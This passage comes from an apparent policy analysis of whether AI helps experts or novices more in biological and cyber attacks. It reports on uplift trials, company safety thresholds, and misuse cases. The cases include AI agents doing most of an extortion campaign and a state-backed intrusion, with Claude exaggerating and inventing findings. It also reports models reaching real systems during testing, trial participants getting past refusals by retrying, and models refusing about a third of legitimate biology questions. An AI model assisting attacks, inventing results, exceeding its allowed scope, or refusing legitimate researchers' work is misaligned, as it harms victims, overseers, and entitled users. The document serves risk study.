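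A proper control group keeps experts' existing ability from exaggerating the measured uplift. If researchers compare experts who have AI with experts who don't, both groups have the same existing ability, so the difference between them is the uplift. Existing ability would inflate the result only if researchers compared assisted experts with unassisted novices. If experts already score near the top, including them is more likely to understate the average gain than to exaggerate it.

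Whether skilled people could already succeed depends on what counts as skilled. According to Anthropic, the specialists who tested Mythos Preview could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. The biologists in its trials had doctorates but could not do so even with the model's help. Amazon's study excluded both groups, but its reasoning applies only to the specialists.

The argument about policy is right that a company whose threshold concerns people with little training has to test such people, but the choice of threshold also needs a defence. Suppose a model raises one person's chance of carrying out an attack from 10% to 30% and another's from zero to 1%. Only the second person is newly enabled in the strict sense, but the model adds 20 times as much risk through the first.

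Gupta and colleagues' position still makes sense if novices vastly outnumber skilled people or are more likely to want to cause harm. Both conditions concern who attacks, which an uplift trial can't measure.

### How safety frameworks describe the attacker

Most company frameworks specify how skilled the attacker is assumed to be, but Gupta and colleagues found that their wording differs. OpenAI's framework refers to "novice actors", Amazon's refers to people who are not experts in the subject, and Google DeepMind's describes attackers by their resources.

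Anthropic has separate thresholds for two kinds of attacker. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

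An earlier version of the second threshold described the attackers' training more directly. According to Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, it concerned a team with the skills of newly qualified biologists that could approach the abilities of a world-class state weapons programme. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a further update to the threshold for new weapons.

The current wording doesn't cover a model that makes expert teams faster and more likely to succeed but can't replace a leading specialist. Anthropic came close to describing such a model in June, when it judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It still concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes.

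Despite that conclusion, Anthropic blocked advanced biology research for ordinary users of Claude Fable 5, the general release of the same model, and planned to give vetted researchers access separately. The threshold alone does not show that the company considered uplift to experts serious enough to act on.

Judging whether a model could replace a leading specialist is also hard. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2 but objects that the decision depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts. Only three rated the model on chemical weapons, and according to Anthropic, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist while the third gave it zero. The review also criticises Anthropic for not having outsiders check the assessment.

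The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, calls the evaluations for the higher threshold "largely vibe checks", because models keep scoring too well on formal tests for the tests to be useful. That makes trials with people more important, but they are slow, and companies release new models every few months. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, Anthropic again placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2 and described it as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced another pair of models in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

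### The missing laboratory trial with experts

No published trial appears to have given trained biologists a laboratory task with and without AI. The evidence on experts therefore comes from written tasks, where a model working alone can match a biologist who uses it. In the lab, people with practical skill might gain much more than novices because they can act on the advice, or much less because they already know how to do the work. Active Site's researchers lean towards experts gaining more, and cite demonstrations in which trained scientists worked faster with AI.

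A conventional trial of experts would have to be very large. If experts finished a task 40% of the time without AI and 50% with it, researchers would need about 390 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. The total of about 780 is five times as many people as Active Site recruited. Comparing the experts' gain with the novices' would take even more people.

Studies could use fewer people if each expert did matched tasks with and without AI, as the METR essay suggests, and if researchers measured time, failed attempts and steps completed as well as final success. Speed matters for misuse because an attacker who finishes sooner has more time to try again and gives the authorities less time to notice. Anthropic said in its Mythos Preview card that it was supporting longer studies of how practical laboratory skill affects the risk.

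### Which claims the evidence supports

Good evidence shows that AI helps novices with written and computer-based biology. Models from mid-2025 are unlikely to have given novices a large advantage in laboratory work, but the evidence does not rule out a modest one. For people with doctorates, small trials run by a single company show that recent models improve written plans, but the plans still contain errors that would make them fail. The evidence outside biology is thinner, and Amazon's results suggest that findings from one field should not be applied to another.

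This evidence doesn't establish that experts gain more than novices. OpenAI's 2024 trial suggests they do, but it tested a model that is now obsolete and found no significant result. The opposite claim, that skilled people gain little because they already know enough, is weaker, because biologists with doctorates made serious mistakes without AI and fewer with it. So a company can't justify lifting biological refusals for trained users by assuming that the model would add nothing to what they can already do.

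## Who gains more in cyber attack and defence

Even a good biological plan has to work in the laboratory, where most of Active Site's novices failed, but computer attacks have no such step. An AI agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, so beginners need much less of the practical skill they lacked in the lab. Some of the checking is also automatic, because an attempt to break in either works or fails. In the earlier calculation about fatal errors in a biological plan, skilled users did better because they repaired mistakes before acting. That ability is less useful to an attacker who can easily try again after a failure and let the model correct its own mistakes.

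Defenders can't rely on trial and error as much as attackers, who will usually discover a bad answer by trying it. If a model reports a flaw, defenders can test whether it is real, but no single test can confirm a report that the code is sound. The owner of a small online shop therefore still needs an engineer's judgement when the model finds nothing wrong.

Attacks on computers are also frequent. According to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, that figure covers only attacks that British officials linked to hostile states. Criminals can try many targets and need only one to give way. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

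$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If AI raises a beginner's chance of breaking into any one target from 1% to 3%, the chance of breaking into at least one of 100 targets rises from 63% to 95%. Trying many targets can therefore make up for some missing skill, although the targets a beginner can break into may not be worth much.

Attackers and defenders need the same output from AI, since a list of flaws helps whoever acts on it first. Defenders have already made visible use of it. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. But in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) describes an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) arguing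 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. One likely reason is that defenders have to decide which findings matter and whether a repair will break something people depend on. Defenders therefore need more skill than attackers to use the same output, which is part of the case for giving vetted defenders special access.

### People of different skill, with and without AI

Few studies seem to compare people of different cyber skill with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Some were novices and others were "technical", a group that included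 people with some background in cyber security. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These figures suggest that AI makes up for missing skill, but they are too uncertain to establish it. If the two tiers were equal in size and about half of each group finished, the margin of error on the 13-point difference between their gains would be about 31 points either way. RAND also chose to study people below the level of expert attackers, so the trial doesn't measure what experts gain.

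Novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them some basic knowledge and the motivation to keep going, rather than helping equally at every step. Safeguards also limited the models' help. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. A model without safeguards might have helped more.

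These results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI coding agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when processes stalled. They conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do what novices and technical users had failed to do with chatbots eight months earlier. However, no novices took part in the rerun, and nobody was defending the target systems.

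If an agent can do the whole task for anyone, uplift is simply what the person could not do before. Let *A* be the agent's success rate and *b* the user's rate without it:

$$U = A - b$$

The weakest users then gain most because their *b* is lowest. This reverses the usual expert advantage, but it does not show that novices use the tool well, since the user contributes very little to *A*.

Money can similarly take the place of skill. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Letting a model process 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, and required no particular technical skill from the person running it.

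Coverage of one large hacking contest gave opposite accounts of who benefits from AI. Hack The Box, a security training company, ran the 72-hour contest, which had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams completed a challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and the gap in solve rates was largest among lower-ranked teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) instead emphasises that elite teams' output rose as much as 4.1-fold.

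Both accounts can be right because they use different measures. Among the top 5% of teams, those with AI had a solve rate 1.69 times that of those without it, a smaller advantage than among lower-ranked teams. But they also worked three to four times as fast. Ratios also make gains look larger for teams that start near zero.

The contest can't settle the question because teams chose whether to use AI and were ranked by their contest results rather than their prior skill. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box warns that entry-level users may produce more work with AI but lack the knowledge to check it, which is the problem of over-reliance. In a contest the platform rejects wrong answers, but at work they might go unnoticed.

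Studies of defence are smaller. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people sorted genuine emails from fraudulent ones and 24 looked for signs of intruders in network data. When they worked with a language model, participants raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer network intrusions. They also did better when they went back to working alone, though practice could explain that as well as learning from the model could. The study was about supporting non-experts, so it shows that AI can help them defend but not whether specialists would gain less.

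Specialists have knowledge of their own systems that outside models lack. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using models to look for weak settings in the institute's own research platform. Much of such work is presumably knowing which settings were deliberate, which gives a legitimate owner an advantage over an intruder.

### What people contributed to known attacks

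Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models include both unskilled and highly skilled people. In August 2025 the company described a criminal who used Claude to build ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have written or repaired the core parts without the model. The criminal's own contribution was deciding what to sell and finding buyers.

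The same report described an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. The person behind it set the aim and gave Anthropic's coding agent standing instructions. The agent did much of the technical work and helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand. This allowed one person to do work that would once have taken a team.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more skilled operation, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that its agent, Claude, did 80 to 90% of the work. The humans chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude and approved a few major decisions, such as when to move from exploring a network to breaking in. They also had to check the results, because Claude exaggerated some findings and invented others. The attackers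 therefore needed the same ability to spot errors that protects honest users, as Chan and colleagues predicted.

Other companies saw less dramatic effects in the same year. Google reported in January 2025 that skilled groups used its Gemini model mostly to work faster, and that the model also helped less skilled groups learn and build tools sooner. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to move faster and had not gained new offensive abilities from its models.

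More recently, in November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise partly to ready-made software for directing AI agents, originally designed for testing defences, combined with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But the attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker nothing he couldn't already get.

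That seems to conflict with RAND's conclusion that agents give novices new abilities. Both can be true if a typical attacker is already competent. AI would then save that attacker time and money, while also letting people who could never have attacked a network do so. It is unclear from the NCSC's statement how many of the recent attackers were newcomers.

Detected cases are also a biased sample. A company can see misuse only on its own service, and skilled attackers are probably better at passing as ordinary customers or may avoid the service altogether. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports an NCSC assessment that only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own offensive models by 2027. Attacks with such models would never appear in a company's threat report. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and an amateur with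 unexpectedly good tools makes a striking story. The reports are good evidence that both kinds of misuse happen, but counting their cases is a poor way to tell which is more common.

### Two factoring records

Two mathematical records set in September 2026 are a lawful example of skilled people directing agents. RSA, a common method of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers when only their product is known. Researchers measure progress on this problem against a public list of challenge numbers. According to Gudipati's *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored one of these numbers, RSA-260, on 3 September, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the larger RSA-896.

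*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) credits both records to people working with AI coding agents. Scientific American had first reported that Lu seemingly used no AI, but noted conflicting statements from Devin, Cognition's own agent. Weis's use of AI is clearer. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 years of single-chip computing time, equivalent to roughly 1,100 chips running continuously.

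*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such results, describes them as faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough, and estimates that the 2048-bit keys now in common use are about 35 billion times harder to break. The agents therefore made a real but limited contribution. Unless the agents suggested it, the people had to recognise that a bigger number could be factored and that old software could run on new hardware. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the number and its factors but doesn't explain how Weis and Claude divided the work.

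Checking the answer took no expertise, since anyone can multiply the two primes together. A beginner would most obviously lack a thousand idle chips, which count as outside resources (X in the formula for assisted capability given earlier) rather than user skill. An amateur with the same agent and hardware might have done as well, though nobody has tried the comparison.

### A network that fell without human help

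In February 2026, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* said that people still needed to work with AI on security tasks because full automation remained difficult. By December, the UK AI Security Institute had evidence that people were no longer needed for at least one kind of attack.

The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to find out whether a model could break into a well-protected system by itself. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that designing, building and securing it took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberately planted way in, but this one did not. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome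 for three OpenAI models, and Constantin adds the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this network, which implies with 95% confidence that its success rate there is at least 78%. The models also came up with theories about how the network behaved, tested them, and wrote or fixed tools when they needed them. According to the institute, no earlier model had done such research in its simulated networks. An attacker would once have needed an expert for this work.

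The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These systems still fail other hard tests more often than not. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of challenges based on real systems (86 of 226), up from 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

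Zero Energy did not measure uplift, because no people took part, but its result undermines the idea that harm from AI depends on the user's skill. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability also leaves out the user. Biological thresholds usually specify the attacker's skill, but a model can reach OpenAI's cyber threshold by attacking hardened targets in new ways when given only a high-level goal. The institute considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached that level.

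Harm may not require a malicious user. According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems while researchers were testing them during the summer of 2026. These accidents would be hard to count as misuse risk, and nobody's expertise made the models more dangerous.

### What user skill can still add

Breaking in is only part of an attack. Attackers also have to choose a worthwhile target, keep the intrusion hidden long enough for it to matter, and turn the result into money, intelligence or damage. The state-backed group in Anthropic's report chose its targets itself, and the ransomware seller needed to know where to find customers. Attackers also need access to a capable model that will carry out harmful requests.

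These remaining tasks could become more valuable as models get better at breaking in. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets in and then handles everything else well. The probabilities below are invented:

| | Chance of getting in, without and with AI | Chance of handling the rest | Chance of success, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1%, 95% | 10% | 0.1%, 9.5% |
| Skilled attacker | 50%, 95% | 60% | 30%, 57% |

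The model makes the skilled attacker and the beginner equally good at breaking in. The beginner's chance of success grows 95-fold, but that is a gain of only about nine percentage points. The skilled attacker gains 27 points because he is more likely to complete the attack after breaking in. The beginner would gain more than the skilled attacker only if his own chance of completing the attack after breaking in were above roughly 29%.

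So autonomous models don't make skill irrelevant, at least while people do the rest of the work, and it is uncertain how long they will. In the extortion campaign, Claude already helped select data and set the ransom. If models become good at those tasks too, the beginner's figure in the second column will rise and the advantage of training will shrink again. A person would then contribute little beyond the intent to attack and the money to fund it.

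Avoiding detection is the hardest of these skills to assess, because neither RAND's challenges nor Zero Energy had defenders trying to stop the attack. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders, although this would cost more and the results would depend on how good the defenders are. An alert security team might stop a clumsy agent that would have succeeded in a network without defenders, and a skilled operator might know when to hold the agent back. The agent might also work too quickly for the team to respond, and then the operator's experience would matter very little.

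An AI company that refused technical help only to people who seem highly trained would do little to stop a beginner who can delegate the technical work. A programming test or security certificate also would not measure the skills that remain useful to an attacker, such as picking victims and profiting from stolen data.

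## How skilled past attackers were, and how many might follow

Uplift trials measure what people can do with AI, but misuse risk also depends on who would try to do harm. Evidence on this comes from past attacks and from estimates of how many people at each skill level might attempt one. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, a database of more than 200,000 terrorist events from 1970 to 2019 lists only 38 that involved biological weapons.

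### A trained group that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million after adjusting for inflation.

The cult's scientists had relevant training. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the head of the biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then viruses at doctoral level. Another senior member was a medical doctor. But the cult was trying to make weapons from bacteria, and the programme's head lacked the tacit knowledge needed to work with them. He was a specialist from a neighbouring field, and Chan and colleagues expect such people to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

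The cult produced tonnes of material and sprayed it in and around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. One member reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of illness. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous strain, but adds that several other obstacles would probably have stopped it if it had. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

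In 1995 the cult killed people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve gas, but its biological programme failed despite having the same money and commitment behind it. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011), a news report on the study's launch at an American think tank, gives Danzig's explanation. He said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but that for biology "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

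A modern AI model might have warned the cult's scientists that their material was harmless, but they may not have listened. Bleek blames the failure as much on the cult's bungling as on the difficulty of the work. Some graduate training and a great deal of money were not enough in the 1990s, though the case doesn't show how close the cult came to succeeding.

### A suspected insider

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters alone. He died in 2008, before any trial. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded in 2011 that this evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The council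 did not assess the FBI's other evidence, so its review weakened part of the case without clearing Ivins.

If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with years of specialist training, legitimate access to the material and a job that any vetting scheme would have counted in his favour. Participants in a Swiss project described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* cited the letters as the only large-scale misuse of research so far. Such an insider would also have needed much less from an AI model than Aum's scientists did, because he could already do the steps they failed at.

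### What two cases can show

Bleek describes Aum's programme and the letters as the only two known efforts of their kind by anyone other than a state. Both seem to have involved trained people, but two cases are too few to establish that experts are the main danger. Even if only 22% of serious attackers had relevant training, two cases picked at random would both involve trained attackers about one time in twenty.

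The known cases are also the ones that went furthest, and untrained people who gave up early probably left little trace. Righetti cites a database of 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. About half of these people appear to have had a STEM degree, so people without technical degrees do try. Public records also miss many attempts. For one toxin, some experts told Righetti that the true number of Americans who intend to use it each year is more than 30 times the number of public incidents.

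Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones if they have been rare only because they are hard. The blogger jefftk, in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, expects a wider range of people to attempt attacks as technology reduces the knowledge, talent and money required. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits. But attacks may also be rare for other reasons. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, and that the COVID-19 pandemic did not seem to increase either group's interest in biological weapons.

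### Counting heads

A rough calculation shows how much the larger number of novices could matter. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass murder if they had the means. A population of 300 million Americans would include 300 such people. Among the country's roughly 200,000 biology PhDs, the expected number would be 0.2, or about a one-in-five chance of even one. Experts would be the greater danger overall only if each expert attacker were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each novice.

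That sounds like an impossible advantage, but a modest advantage at each step becomes a very large one when an attack has many steps. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model of this. An attacker has to pass through *N* separate steps, from forming the intention to releasing a weapon. The chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the attacker's power, a general measure of capability and resources, and powerful attackers are much rarer than weak ones. The share of successful attacks that comes from people with power *x* can then be written as

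$$R(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}\,p(x)^N$$

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of passing one step and *α* sets how quickly people become rarer as power increases. The first factor favours weak attackers because there are so many of them. The second favours powerful ones, and does so more strongly with each extra step.

Sandberg and Nelson conclude that an attack, if one occurred, would probably come from a powerful attacker, even though there are far more weak ones. But weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source as an attack takes fewer steps.

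The head-count example can illustrate this with two groups instead of a continuous range. Let each of the 300 novices have a 0.2 chance of passing any step, and each expert a 0.8 chance. These chances are invented. The expected numbers of successful attacks are:

| Steps | 300 novices | 0.2 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.066 |
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.0008 | 0.034 |

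An expert is four times as likely as a novice to pass each step, but novices outnumber experts 1,500 to one. Over five steps, an expert's advantage grows to 4⁵ = 1,024, which is too small to offset the difference in numbers. Over six steps it grows to 4⁶ = 4,096, so experts as a group are the greater danger when there are six or more steps.

Now suppose an attack has six steps and AI raises novices' chance of success at each one from 0.2 to 0.4, and experts' from 0.8 to 0.95. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.019 to 1.23 among novices and from 0.052 to 0.15 among experts. The novices' total grows 64-fold because their chance doubles at each of the six steps, while the experts' total nearly triples. With AI, experts would be the greater danger only if an attack had nine or more steps.

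Doubling a novice's chance at every step is a generous assumption, because Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices on its core tasks. If AI helped in this way with only three of the six steps, the totals would be 0.15 for novices and 0.09 for experts, so novices would still overtake experts, but only narrowly.

### A model that people cite for opposite conclusions

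Later papers have not always described the 2020 result accurately. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Montague attributed to Sandberg and Nelson the view that graduate students and hobbyists, as a class, "represent the bulk of the danger", but they wrote this about a short chain of steps and reached the opposite conclusion for a long one.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the model differently, treating easier steps as equivalent to fewer steps. This is reasonable up to a point, since a novice with a 0.4 chance of success at each of six steps is about as likely to complete them all as one with a 0.2 chance at each of three and a half. By the paper's ratings, access to ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could ease four of the seven steps in its chain. In the example above, experts pose 11 times as much danger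 as novices. If those four steps were removed completely, novices would pose 23 times as much danger as experts. But making a step slightly easier is very different from removing it, and the paper's ratings are subjective.

The head-count argument and the worked example also assume that experts and novices are equally likely to attempt an attack, that the steps are independent, that no step is much harder than the others, and that every successful attack does the same damage.

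### Whether experts are as likely to try

Righetti doubts the first assumption. People who work in a biology laboratory are more likely to think of a biological attack, and anyone who expects to succeed has more reason to try one. Aum, for example, turned to chemical weapons after its biological ones failed. Righetti therefore estimates that biology PhDs are ten times as likely as other science graduates to attempt to cause an epidemic, though the estimate for each group could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

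The estimates cover the whole world and count only people who could afford the equipment. They compare the present with a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a known virus in a laboratory and also helps them plan an attack. The bottom row is the product of the central estimates, including Righetti's allowance for practical obstacles outside the laboratory.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and technology graduates | Everyone else |
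|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, now and with AI | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million, now and with AI | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Share of expected attacks, now and with AI | 74%, 21% | 19%, 60% | 6%, 18% |

On these figures, experts account for most of the danger today but would account for about a fifth of it in the AI scenario. Their share would fall even though the danger from them would double, because the danger from everyone else would grow much faster. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group would rise from 0.15% to about 1% (range 0.15% to 13%).

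The worked example is just as sensitive to intent. If experts were ten times as likely to try, two would try instead of 0.2, and they would be the greater danger with four or more steps. With AI and six steps, they would account for 1.47 expected successes against the novices' 1.23, so the novices would no longer overtake them. But Righetti also assumes that people without doctorates would become twice as likely to try once they knew AI could help them, which would put the novices ahead again.

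Nobody can observe these rates directly. It is also unclear whether the one person in a million in the head-count argument would attack this year or at some point in their life, and the expected number of attacks could be many times larger under one reading than the other.

### Steps that depend on each other

The simple calculation gives every novice the same chance at each step, which hides the few who are unusually able. Suppose 30 of the 300 novices have a 0.5 chance at each step and the other 270 have a chance of about 0.17, which keeps the average at 0.2. Over six steps, the novices' expected successes rise from 0.019 to 0.47, nearly all of it from the talented 30. That is nine times the experts' total, without any help from AI. The experts' lead in the simple calculation may therefore depend on treating novices as identical.

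Righetti makes a related adjustment because someone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable or determined than most people, and so more likely to overcome the practical obstacles that follow. Multiplying the average success rates for the two stages would therefore underestimate the likelihood of an attack by a novice.

Determination may matter as much as talent. In a survey that Righetti uses, the median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of making the virus after trying for three months and a 7% chance after a year. But Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month, only about a third would continue for three months and one in twelve for a year. An AI model would therefore have to produce results within three to six months to make much difference to most novices. The few who persisted for years would gain enough training that they would no longer be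 novices.

The steps also depend on each other when attackers work together. If five novices each had a 20% chance at each step, and only one of them had to succeed, the group would have a 67% chance of passing any one step and a 9% chance of passing all six, compared with 0.006% for a novice working alone. Real groups would do worse, because people with similar backgrounds tend to fail at the same things, and recruiting accomplices risks alerting the police. Even so, the head-count argument leaves out groups like Aum, as do Righetti's estimates, which cover at most five people. Nelson herself later co-wrote the *TIME* essay that criticised the focus on lone attackers.

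### When one step is much harder than the rest

Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely determines who can succeed. Montague argues that testing is that step for an attacker who wants to cause a global catastrophe. The attacker would need a new agent that spreads by itself, and nobody can calculate from an agent's design how it will spread through a real population. Finding out would take repeated testing, which Montague estimates is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. If so, only well-funded groups that mean to do harm are a serious threat, and restricting access to tools or knowledge achieves little. Montague would rather governments look for signs of such a large project.

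Montague does not derive the figure for difficulty from data. The argument also applies only to new agents and the largest disasters. An attacker who used a known agent could avoid the testing, though Montague expects the damage to be smaller because doctors and officials would know how to respond. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed did not think any single step would stop every attempt. They described several barriers that each stop some attackers, so the effects of removing more than one multiply.

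A less extreme version of the argument concerns physical work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that an attacker must pass every stage, so if the physical stages remain very hard, even very large help with information may barely raise the overall chance of success. Suppose one of the six steps in the example is physical work that AI can't make easier, and that novices pass it 1% of the time and experts half the time. With AI help on the other five, expected successes would be 0.03 for novices and 0.08 for experts. AI would still multiply the novices' expected successes by 32, but experts would remain the greater danger.

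The hard step stops protecting people if it becomes easy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that AI agents and laboratory automation may turn some physical barriers into information problems. A novice who can pay to have a step done no longer needs the skill to do it.

### How much damage each attack does

Counting successful attacks treats them all as equally harmful. Righetti's model also does this, assigning an average of 2.5 million deaths to any epidemic that takes hold, regardless of who starts it. Righetti suggests that later work should examine whether more sophisticated attackers would cause deadlier epidemics.

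Experts' attacks might kill more people than novices' attacks, because a skilled attacker can choose a more dangerous agent and notice when something has gone wrong. In the worked example with AI and equal intent, novices account for about eight times as many successes as experts. Experts would still be the greater danger if their attacks killed more than eight times as many people on average. That is possible, since Righetti's range for the deaths in a single epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. But no lone attacker, expert or novice, has ever caused a deliberate epidemic of this kind, so the difference can't be estimated from past cases.

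## Trusted-access programmes and the cost of refusing professionals

Nearly everyone who asks a model about viruses or software flaws has an honest reason, whether the few attackers are mostly experts or novices. Refusals meant to stop attackers also stop these people, and probably stop specialists most often, because their ordinary work looks dangerous. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to offer specialists trusted access, which gives applicants who pass vetting help that the companies refuse to everyone else.

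### How often models refuse legitimate biology

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) compared how four models handled a set of legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%. Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none.

A university or hospital that buys access to a model can't undo these refusals. It can add its own filter, but that filter only sees the answers the AI company lets through. Let *P* be 1 if the company refuses a request and 0 if it doesn't, and let *D* be 1 if the customer's filter blocks the answer. The final outcome is then

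$$I = P + (1-P)D$$

where 1 means that the user doesn't get the answer. Since *I* can never be smaller than *P*, a customer can only add refusals. Mahato set a limit of 20% on how many legitimate questions a system could interfere with, and neither Claude model could meet it, however loosely the customer set the filter.

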